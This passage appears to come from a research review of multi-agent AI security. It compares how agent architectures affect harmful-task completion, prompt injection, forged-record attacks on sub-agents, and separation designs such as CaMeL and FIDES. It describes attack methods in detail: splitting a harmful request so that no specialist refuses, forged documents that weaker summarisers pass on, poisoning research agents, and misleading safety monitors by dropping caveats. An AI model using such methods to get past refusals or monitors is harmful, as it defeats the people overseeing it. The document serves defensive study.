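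In the most thorough comparison of arrangements, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave harmful tasks directly to the system, as a malicious user would, so the study doesn't test prompt injection. They used 100 web browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop computer tasks.

The experiments covered 13 configurations. One is a lone agent with all the tools. Three have an orchestrator and a single executor, and differ in whether the orchestrator hands over a rough plan, a detailed plan or one step at a time. In another three, the orchestrator divides the tools among two, three or four specialists. Two have four specialists and no orchestrator. In one of these (a chain), the specialists work in a fixed order, and in the other (a mesh), they delegate freely to one another. The last four are versions of the four-specialist systems in which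 agents can see more of what has already happened.

The researchers also recorded how far each harmful task got. The system could refuse while planning, refuse after an agent had received its part of the work, take some harmful actions without finishing, or complete the task. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Configuration | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
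| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator, one executor, rough plan | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator, one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator, one executor, one step at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
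| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

If the four configurations with extra visibility are included, GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks in a team than alone in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the pattern differs sharply between environments. On browser tasks, handing the work to a single executor seems to have slightly reduced harmful completions, while dividing it between two specialists almost quadrupled them. On coding tasks, even a single executor increased them. Among the four-specialist systems, the one with an orchestrator was the most dangerous on browser tasks and the least dangerous on coding tasks, where the chain was by far the worst. Small differences in the table, such as 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance.

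The researchers' main explanation is that dividing a task hides its purpose. In one example, the user asked for an email that impersonated a supplier to extract confidential project details. The lone agent refused. The orchestrator with four specialists split the request into small jobs: filling in the address, the subject and the message, then clicking "send". Each specialist saw only its own instruction, and none refused.

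This can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator sees the entire request. On browser tasks, the lone agent refused 75% of harmful requests while planning, and the orchestrator with four specialists refused only 45%. With a single executor and a rough plan, the orchestrator refused 94%. All three setups used GPT-4o and received the same requests. The orchestrator's instructions may be part of the cause. In the setup with specialists, the instructions told it to choose which agent should act next and on which page element, which perhaps drew its attention away from the purpose of the task.

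Newer models were much less sensitive to the arrangement. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the browser tasks or 1.2% of the coding tasks. It did worse on desktop tasks, completing 11.4% alone and up to 15.9% with a single executor, a difference of only two tasks out of 44. Weaker models reacted more like GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists.

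Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, also focused on malicious requests, and their results favour teams somewhat more. They compared a lone GPT-4o agent with five multi-agent designs on four sets of tasks. One combination is missing, and the team completed fewer harmful tasks than the lone agent in 12 of the remaining 19 comparisons.

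Some of these gains overstate the improvement in safety. On one set of coding tasks, a decentralised team built with the LangGraph framework completed 24.5% of the harmful tasks, while the lone agent completed 62.5%. But the team attempted another 40.7% and failed, compared with 9.9% for the lone agent, so much of the team's apparent safety came from failing at the task.

The part of their study closest to prompt injection adds malicious instructions to an otherwise harmless request. The lone agent carried these out 81.5% of the time. Two designs with an orchestrator did so less often (70.7% and 75.6%), and a third did so more often (92.5%). The rates for the two decentralised designs were 84.0% and 99.0%. So systems that would look the same on a diagram can differ by more than 20 percentage points. However, these instructions came with the user's request rather than through content that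 an agent read.

Hagag and colleagues did not test indirect injection either, and they say it may interact with architecture differently. Their specialists can take different actions, but they do not differ in whether they read untrusted content. The study is good evidence that dividing a task can weaken a model's refusals, but not that it exposes an honest user to attacks by outsiders.

### How much each agent can see

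Designers also have to decide how much of the shared history each agent can read. Hagag and colleagues found that this choice had no consistent effect when the user was malicious. Letting every agent read the full history raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful completions on coding tasks from 17.5% to 23.8% with an orchestrator, but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. On desktop tasks, full access raised the mesh's rate from 13.6% to 18.2%. Rates on browser tasks hardly changed.

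The results may be mixed because more context makes an agent more likely to notice that the user wants something harmful, but also gives it more information to help it carry out the request. Prompt injection is different because the user's purpose is innocent and the shared history may contain the attacker's text. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments with self-copying instructions, showing every agent the full history helped the attack.

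*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies an extreme case of sharing. GPT-4o-mini controls several simulated household robots, and by default it receives all their observations in a single prompt and returns one action for each robot. If an attacker plants text in one robot's surroundings, such as a printed notice on a kitchen counter, the model reads it when choosing every robot's action, so the injection can affect robots that never came near the notice.

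Giving each robot its own call to the model made the attack less successful but did not stop it, possibly because other parts of the system, including the planner, still read a shared prompt. Each injected condition had only five runs. The researchers also inserted the text directly into the observations instead of having a camera read it, so the success rates are probably too high for real robots. Still, the case shows that counting agents can be misleading, because a system with five robots may have only one model that reads everything, and it then responds to prompt injection much like a single agent.

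### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give a lone agent all of the team's tools, expose both to the same planted content and let attackers adapt to each. It would also measure how well each system does its legitimate work, because a system that fails at most tasks will also do little harm. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, the mesh had the lowest rate of harmful completions of any four-specialist system with private memory, but it completed only 81% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the lone agent.

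According to Arora and colleagues, Peigné and colleagues (2025) tried to stop malicious instructions from spreading by giving agents safety instructions and memories of handling such input safely. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the resulting "multi-agent security tax", in which stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents worse at working together. This doesn't show whether the team was more vulnerable than a single agent before the defences were added.

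None of the studies meets all the conditions for a fair test. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, say that no existing evaluation varies the attack, the defence and the architecture together in realistic multi-agent settings. They built the ORBIT software framework to make such tests possible. It supports indirect prompt injection, but their first comparison of defences covers malicious users, compromised agents and collusion instead.

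Better models make the comparison harder. If a fixed set of attacks never works, as happened when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it can't show a difference between architectures. Researchers will need attackers who adapt to the newest models and put as much effort into attacking the lone agent as into attacking the team.

The experiments show that splitting work across agents can amplify prompt injection. The best evidence comes from OMNI-LEAK, because the attacker's goal stayed the same and leaks usually became more frequent when an orchestrator was added. But the experiments don't support a general rule that more agents mean more risk, since some teams did better than the lone agent and adding agents outside the attack's route had no consistent effect.

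These experiments also don't test the strongest version of the opposing claim, which is about a planner that never receives untrusted text. In OMNI-LEAK, Magentic-One and the systems that Liang and colleagues attacked, agents that read untrusted content could pass free text to agents that decide what happens next. Poor results for this ordinary kind of delegation are not evidence against a planner kept separate from that text.

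## What is lost when a weaker agent reads for a stronger one

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker's text passes from one agent to another. A sub-agent can also cause harm by leaving text out. When it summarizes a forged file, it may keep the main claim and drop the details that reveal the forgery. The orchestrator then never sees the evidence that would have made it suspicious, however good it is at spotting forgeries.

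Agent software condenses material like this on purpose. According to *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a sub-agent reads in a separate context and returns only a summary, so that search results and file contents don't fill up the main conversation. OpenAI gives similar advice for its coding agent, Codex.

### The forged-record experiment

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* measures this loss when someone has planted a forgery. The researchers invented 180 facts so that no model could know the answers from its training. One was which of two people with similar names designed the "Velra compact". The system had to search a store of files and choose between the two names. The store held one genuine record of the fact, a forgery that supported the wrong name, and many unrelated files.

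The researchers tried several kinds of forgery:

- Correction: a notice that someone has amended the earlier record.
- Archivist's note: a signed comment by a senior archivist that others have misread the record.
- Repetition: several later sources that give the wrong answer.
- Combination: all of the above, spread over five documents.

Every forgery was dated earlier than the record it corrected and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. The researchers also made a "clean" version of the correction with neither flaw.

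In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the sub-agents ran on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the sub-agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers did not change either product's code, but they made the orchestrators delegate. In Claude Code, they removed the orchestrator's file tools. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check that it had. They also wrote a 200-line program that let them control details the products hide.

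The table shows failures out of 180, unless it lists another total. A failure means that the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forger's answer with it. A dash means there is no figure.

| System | Forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads | Weaker model works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Combination | 1 | 75 | 0 | 136 |
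| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Code | Correction | 31 | 128 | – | – |
| Claude Code | Clean correction | 175 | 173 | – | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 | 58 |
| Codex | Combination | 99 | 122 | – | – |
| Codex | Correction | 172 | 180 | – | – |
| Codex | Clean correction | 180 | 180 | – | – |
| Codex | Repetition | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Researchers' program | Combination | 27 | 149 | – | – |
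| Researchers' program | Repetition | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 | – |

The combination worked on Opus 5 once when it read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku read them for it. Codex went from no failures to 44 on the archivist's note. These gaps are too large to be due to chance.

In other rows, delegation made little or no difference. Codex accepted the correction 172 times without a sub-agent, so delegation could hardly increase that number. The clean correction fooled both orchestrators almost every time, which is unsurprising because it had no flaw to notice. Codex ignored repetition whichever model did the reading.

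The paper reports that strong models reading for themselves failed twice in 1,080 trials, but that count covers only four of the eleven rows. Across all eleven, they failed in 686 of 2,340 trials, or 29%. Delegation does harm when a forgery has a flaw that the orchestrator would notice but the sub-agent misses. Because the researchers designed their forgeries so that only a careful reader would catch them, these rates don't show how often a real forgery would succeed.

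### Weak readers or delegation itself?

To check whether summaries garble facts even when nobody has planted a forgery, the researchers had both products delegate reading from stores without one. Neither product gave a wrong answer on any of the 180 facts. Using a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator also removed nearly all the failures. The failures therefore seem to come mainly from weak readers, and delegating to a careful one does little harm.

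The setups also worded the task differently. The strong model reading for itself had to choose between two names, while the orchestrator asked a sub-agent more loosely to summarise the files. The researchers could match the wording only in their own program. But strong sub-agents in the two products also got the looser requests and hardly ever failed, so the wording alone can't be the cause.

In the researchers' program, orchestrators such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 failed on 92 to 148 of the 180 facts with weaker sub-agents, and on 1 to 6 with sub-agents running on their own model. The worst sub-agent, gpt-oss-20b, beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on most standard benchmarks but caused more failures here (148 against 118, both with Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator). General model rankings may therefore be a poor guide to which models will notice a forgery.

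The paper's title overstates its results. On the archivist's note, Claude Code with delegation failed about as often as Haiku alone, but on the combination it failed much less often (75 against 136), which suggests that Opus still caught some of what Haiku missed. Of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong alone, the system got 57 wrong, almost exactly the number expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated. Some of this mismatch is noise, since repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. Still, testing the sub-agent alone gives only a rough idea of how often the system will fail, and hardly any idea of which facts it will get wrong.

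The researchers also say each product starts the cheaper sub-agent by default, which doesn't fit current versions. According to Anthropic's release notes, *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), Claude Code's built-in agent for exploring files now runs on the main conversation's model, up to Opus, instead of on Haiku. Codex sub-agents also inherit the main model unless someone chooses another. But both companies suggest cheaper models to save money, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra for scanning and reviewing large files, which is similar to the job it did badly here.

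### What the sub-agents left out

Claude Code shows what a sub-agent reports, so the researchers could check what evidence Haiku's reports left out. When Opus read the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials, but Haiku reported the problem in only 96.

When the report left out the warning, Opus gave the wrong answer in 54 of 84 trials (64%). When the report included it, Opus was still wrong in 21 of 96 (22%). If every report had included the warning and Opus had been wrong 22% of the time, there would have been about 39 wrong answers instead of 75. On this rough calculation, the omission accounts for about half of the harm, and the way Opus handles reports accounts for most of the rest.

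However, Haiku may have left out the warning mostly in trials that were harder anyway. The archivist's note supports the explanation less strongly. Haiku left out the warning even more often there (in 125 of 180 reports), but the failure rate was 7% with the warning and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found a similar loss with no attacker involved. Models acting as safety monitors reviewed 40 requests that should go ahead only with proper authorisation, such as granting a contractor access to a dashboard. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the requests when a note described the authorisation as unverified, and 98% when the note declared the action authorised. Models that shortened such notes for an agent's memory dropped the "unverified" status 36% to 90% of the time.

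Keeping the wording about verification did not fully solve the problem. A better summariser kept it 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to open with the authorisation and put the caveat at the end. Something similar may explain why Opus sometimes made mistakes even when it could see the warning, though Hu tested mainly small open models, and Opus may read caveats more carefully.

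The way a report arrives also affects whether models accept it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, models accepted a forged report in 102 of 120 trials when it came back as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 when the same text came as a message from a fellow agent.

The researchers suggest another cause, which they call suppressed verification. In the combination test, Opus averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated, so delegation may remove the chance to compare records. The attack also failed in a code repository, where one search is enough to check a claim, but it worked in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive.

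The researchers present this only as a hypothesis, because delegation also changes what the orchestrator looks at. The lower count in Claude Code also has a simpler possible explanation. The researchers had removed the orchestrator's file tools, so it couldn't have opened the genuine record to check. They have not run a proper test, which would keep the delegation the same and either force or forbid one look at the original record.

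### Errors that pass up a chain

The same researchers simulated a longer chain, in which an attacking agent talked a worker into a wrong answer, the worker wrote a report, and an aggregator answered the question from that report alone. They tested five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials.

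An aggregator in that position could hardly do better, because the facts were fictional, it had no access to the source, and the question had only two possible answers. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a factuality error, which is a false claim, from a faithfulness error, which is a claim that the agent's evidence doesn't support. The aggregators were wrong about the facts but faithful to their evidence, so a check that only compares an agent's answer with its inputs would have missed all 751 errors.

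Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of how a false claim spreads through a team. Let β be the chance that one misled agent passes the claim to an agent that reads its output, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim again in a given round. For agents arranged in layers, the best fit was β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so the claim usually got through and almost never went away. An agent that reads the output of k misled agents adopts the claim with probability

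1 − (1 − β)^k

if each influences it independently. With β = 0.92, one misled agent gives a 92% chance and two give more than 99%. Consulting more workers therefore doesn't help if the same forgery has fooled them all.

A stronger aggregator may not help either. In another simulation in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, a forged document changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol every time, while a colleague's bare assertion never did. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 8% of the time for the document and 51% for the assertion. Across 18 models, those that best resisted assertions tended to be the most easily misled by documents. Giving documents more weight than bare assertions is sensible, but it leaves a model exposed when the document is false.

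### Restoring the evidence

When the researchers gave the aggregators the source as well as the report, errors fell to zero in 780 trials, although the workers were as misled as before. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) supports a similar remedy for losses without an attacker. Most of the knowledge lost in a series of handoffs was lost when agents summarised earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record prevented that loss.

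The researchers also tried lighter remedies with real agent software, where 15 of 40 trials failed without any defence. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced the failures to 3. Adding a verifier that was told only that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show which remedy is better. No trials failed when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself.

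The simple warning worked surprisingly well, given that similar instructions helped much less in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). In that paper, Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models document summaries from a sub-agent, after replacing one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer said that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. The models repeated the false claim 40% of the time on average, and 95% of the time in a harder test with questions about long documents.

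Telling six of the models to verify conflicting information with further tool calls lowered the rate only from 39% to 35%. Telling them to compare the summary with their own knowledge lowered it to 29%, but their accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 68% to 64%.

The most likely reason for the different results is how much an agent could check once it had doubts. In the forged-record experiment, the genuine record was still in the store. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the sub-agent returned a prepared summary without the source text, which left little to check it against. Another of their tests suggests that doubt alone isn't enough to stop an agent from repeating false information. When a tool for running code returned false numbers, two Qwen models sometimes gave the false number anyway, and in 88% to 96% of those runs their reasoning mentioned a conflict.

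Suspicion can also make a system reject true information, such as the genuine corrections in real archives, and the 40 trials didn't measure that. When Hu instructed monitors to require explicit verification, some models approved fewer risky requests, but Llama 3.1 8B also began to refuse many legitimate ones. Hu recommends, but did not build or test, software that stores a claim's verification status separately and keeps it attached to the claim, so that the status doesn't depend on how each agent words its summary.

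### False data and hijacked actions

The forgeries differ from prompt injection because they contain no instructions. The models resisted explicit instructions to automated readers everywhere the researchers planted them. The forgeries that worked changed the system's answer to a question the user had asked, whereas the attack by Triedman and colleagues made the system run a program the user had never asked for. The forged-record experiment is therefore not evidence that delegation makes hijacked actions more likely. OMNI-LEAK's mixed-model runs, in which weak sub-agents undid much of a strong orchestrator's caution, are closer to such evidence.

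False data can still be useful to an attacker. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that search the web and write reports on subjects such as investments and antivirus software. Adding as few as 13 words to one frequently retrieved page on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could put the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of the reports on a topic.

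False data can also change the effect of an action the user requested. Suppose an assistant looks up a supplier's bank account and then pays an invoice. A forged record with a different account number could redirect the money without changing the assistant's plan.

The forged record can't make a privileged planner add a payment, but the planner also can't detect that the record has an impossible date or lacks its catalogue line, because it never reads the record. The most reliable remedy in the experiments was to show the source to the model that makes the decision, and strict separation rules that out.

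*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a related gap in CaMeL, which uses such a planner. CaMeL tracks where the data passed to tools came from, but it doesn't inspect the final answer to the user, so a summary can pass on planted text.

An orchestrator that relies on ordinary sub-agents usually doesn't see the source either, so the strict design is at a disadvantage here only against a strong agent that reads everything itself. That agent is exposed to injection. Some of the checking can also happen outside the planner. The quarantined reader can be a capable model, and the results for equally strong sub-agents suggest that such a reader would catch many of these forgeries. Ordinary software could check for a missing catalogue line or an impossible date. But neither measure would help much against the clean correction, which fooled Opus 175 times out of 180 even when Opus read the files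 itself.

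## How separating the planner from untrusted content works

In Willison's two-model design, the protection comes from the ordinary software that sits between the privileged planner and the quarantined reader.

### The email summary, step by step

In Willison's example, the user asks for a summary of the latest email. Regular software, which he calls the Controller, interacts with the user, runs the tools and calls both models.

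1. The Controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and gives the result a name, `$VAR1`.
3. The Controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The Controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends this prompt to the reader and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. It tells the planner only that the summary is finished.
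6. The planner asks the Controller to show the user a short introduction followed by `$VAR2`.
7. The Controller fills in the summary and displays it.

Both variables are opaque values. In step 5, an ordinary orchestrator would have received the summary itself.

Now suppose the email tells the assistant to delete the mailbox. The reader may well obey, but it can only write text, so the result is a strange summary in `$VAR2`. The planner receives the same words as it would have for an honest email. If r is the user's request and m and m′ are any two emails, then for every action a that the planner might choose,

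P(a | r, m) = P(a | r, m′)

The planner can still make a bad plan, but the attacker has no influence over it.

### What may safely cross back

A planner that knows nothing about an email can't decide what to do about it. Willison therefore allows an exception. The reader may sort text into a fixed set of categories, and the planner may see the answer once the Controller software has checked it. For example, if the categories are "urgent", "ordinary" and "junk", the Controller passes on an answer that is exactly one of those words and rejects anything else, even one of those words with an explanation added.

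This is safe because the developer has approved every answer the planner could receive. An attacker with full control of the reader can only choose one of three words. An answer from n categories carries at most log₂ n bits, or about 1.6 bits for three categories. A free-text summary, however, can hold a complete set of instructions, and no software can reliably tell whether it does.

An attacker can still make the reader choose the wrong category. If the planner forwards every urgent email to the user's manager, an attacker can get a message forwarded by making the reader label it urgent. The developer has to make sure that the action each category triggers is acceptable even when an attacker picks the category.

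It is unclear whether keeping untrusted text short makes it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could learn about untrusted software through a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether this is safe, because a name that short can still read like a command.

### The gap in the two-model design

Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a flaw in his own design. He learned of it from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL.

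In one example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner can lay out the steps without seeing the notes: find the notes, have the reader extract the address and the name, fetch the document, and send it.

Someone who can edit the notes can't add a step to this plan, but can get the reader to return a different address. The planner passes that address on without reading it, and the Controller sends the document as planned, but to the attacker.

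Security researchers distinguish between control flow, which is the choice and order of actions, and data flow, which is the movement of values into and out of those actions. Willison's design protects the control flow, but the attack on Bob's document goes through the data flow. Checking the format doesn't stop it, because the attacker's address is a valid email address.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") keeps the two models and adds controls on the data.

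CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs, whereas the planner in Willison's original design asks for one action at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models already write it well. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the restricted form leaves out user-defined and recursive functions.

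The program can contain branches, such as adding a deadline to the calendar if the notes mention one. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity allows untrusted data to select among the branches the planner wrote, but not to add new ones. Someone who tampers with the notes could therefore trigger the calendar entry, but not an email that appears nowhere in the program.

**An interpreter runs the program.** It is ordinary software that executes each line, calls the tools and tracks which values came from which others. The quarantined reader is one of the functions the program can call. It receives some text and a question, and returns a value in the format the program specifies.

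**Every value carries labels** that record where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value built from several others needs a label that reflects all of them. The usual rule, set out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is that only people who may read every source may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. The rule is reversed for labels that record who could have written the data. These must include everyone who could write to either document, since the combined text could contain work by any of them.

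**Security policies check each tool call.** A policy is a short Python function that runs without a language model. Just before a tool runs, the interpreter gives the policy the tool's arguments and their labels, and the policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

### One request, with and without an injection

A simplified program for the request about Bob could look like this, with `reader` standing for a call to the quarantined model:

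```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = reader("Bob's email address", notes, format = email_address)
title    = reader("document Bob asked for", notes, format = text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

Suppose the policy for `send_email` allows the call if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment, and otherwise the system asks the user. Suppose also that Bob can read the project plan but not the payroll file.

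| | Honest notes | Attacker changes the address | Attacker changes the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | As above | The same | The same |
| `address` | Bob's | The attacker's | Bob's |
| `document` | Project plan | Project plan | Payroll file |
| May the recipient read it? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | The email goes out | The system asks the user | The system asks the user |

The value in `address` has the same provenance in all three runs because it always comes from the notes through the reader, so provenance alone can't show that someone changed the address. This policy catches the change because it compares the recipient with the people who are allowed to read the document. A stricter policy that accepted only addresses from trusted sources would also have caught it, but would have held up the legitimate email too.

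Some tampering still gets through. If the altered notes name an outdated project plan that Bob is also allowed to read, the check succeeds and Bob receives the wrong document.

This kind of policy also applies to only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, which is a rule about the whole run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planner's program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner details of the violation so that it can write a better program. This check is possible because the whole plan exists in advance as code that other software can analyse.

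### The original results

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. For the security tests, AgentDojo pairs each task with several attacker goals and plants the attacker's instructions in data the agent is likely to read. The version in *SecureClaw* (2026) has 629 such pairs. Software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

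CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the revised CaMeL paper of June 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* repeats an earlier figure of 67%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks.

A near-zero attack success rate mainly confirms that CaMeL works as designed, because most of these attacks try to make the agent take extra actions, and no wording of an attack can make CaMeL's planner add one. The task completion rate is more useful, but it depends heavily on the setup. When *SecureClaw* reran CaMeL in 2026, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

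### Other places to draw the boundary

CaMeL belongs to a family of designs that differ in what the planner may read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several as general patterns. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which uses labels to decide what the planner may read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets data through to the planner only if it belongs to certain simple types.

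| Design | What the model choosing actions may read | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results, once it has fixed the list of actions | The details of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A checked answer about each document | How the system treats that document |
| Two-model design | Names of variables and fixed categories | The contents of the variables and the choice of category |
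| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | No untrusted content | Values and choice of branch, within the policies |
| FIDES | Trusted data, names of variables and any variables it opens | Whatever the policies allow |
| Type-directed separation | Numbers, yes-or-no answers, fixed options and names of variables | Whether the answers are true |

Plan-then-execute is the least restrictive of these. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient.

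Control-flow integrity is a weak protection when the tools in the plan are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce gives each document its own reader. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, each reader decides whether its file is an invoice, and the system emails the ones that are. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounting, but they could have done that with a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect what happens to the other files, because their readers never see it.

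### Labels that limit the planner

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as versions of Willison's design, but FIDES's planner is less isolated than CaMeL's. FIDES works one action at a time and hides only data that is less trustworthy than what the planner has already read. For example, it replaces a stranger's email with a variable but leaves a date from a trusted source visible.

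The planner may also open a variable and read it. Its context then counts as untrusted, which restricts what it can do afterwards. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments come from trusted data.
- A tool may send data out only if everyone who will receive the data has permission to read it.

Developers can apply the first policy more finely. They might require a trusted recipient for a message but let its text depend on a web search.

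FIDES also considers how much information an answer can hold. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if a recent email asks for a meeting. The planner has the reader answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could cause a false event with false details to be created, but couldn't make the planner do anything else.

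Tasks like this are fairly common. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the planner needs information from the data before it can choose its actions. These include over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

In tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without its policies. With the policies on, none succeeded. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo recorded as successes but the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored after checking them by hand.

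FIDES with policies completed 50% of the tasks, averaged over the four environments. An ordinary agent with similar policies completed 42%, and an ordinary agent without policies completed 84%. The researchers emphasise the gain over the restricted agent, but a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably care more about the loss compared with the unrestricted one. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the lead over the restricted agent grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. The tests left out the restriction on the format of the reader's answers, so they don't show how well yes-or-no answers work in practice.

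### Answers that cannot hold an instruction

Jacob and colleagues tested restricted answers. In their design, the reader may send the planner whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, and may put free text only in opaque variables. They say earlier designs let nothing back to the planner, which overlooks Willison's exception for categories, but they take restricted answers much further than he did.

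They built three applications:

- **Shopping:** The reader scores each product review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling:** The reader turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. The description of the meeting stays in an opaque variable.
- **Bug fixing:** The reader turns a bug report into a category of bug and a list of suspicious places in the code, given as file and line numbers. A model that hasn't seen the report proposes repairs. A judge that has seen it picks one and returns only its number.

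| Application | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a score or a time slot gives the planner most of what it needs. A bug report loses much more information when the reader reduces it to categories and line numbers, and the agent solved about a third fewer bugs. The researchers also needed considerable trial and error to find the right format.

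The 98.9% for an undefended GPT-5.2 is surprisingly high for such a recent model, but the planted text asked only for an extra file and came at the end of a report the agent had been told to act on. A more obviously harmful request might have failed more often.

A long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. They don't claim to prevent misinformation. Although one dishonest review can hardly move a median, many can, and the planner can't detect that they all sound alike.

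### What the designs guarantee

For a single agent with a strict planner, the guarantee is that nothing an attacker writes in untrusted content can make the system take an action outside the plan. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request is honest and contains no text from an attacker.
- The system's own instructions and the descriptions of its tools are trustworthy.
- The builder has correctly identified which sources are untrusted.
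- The software never shows untrusted text to the planner, even by accident.

The last assumption is easy to break. If a tool fails and the software sends the planner an error message that quotes an email, the stranger's words enter the planner's context. The fake error in Triedman and colleagues' experiments shows how useful that would be to an attacker.

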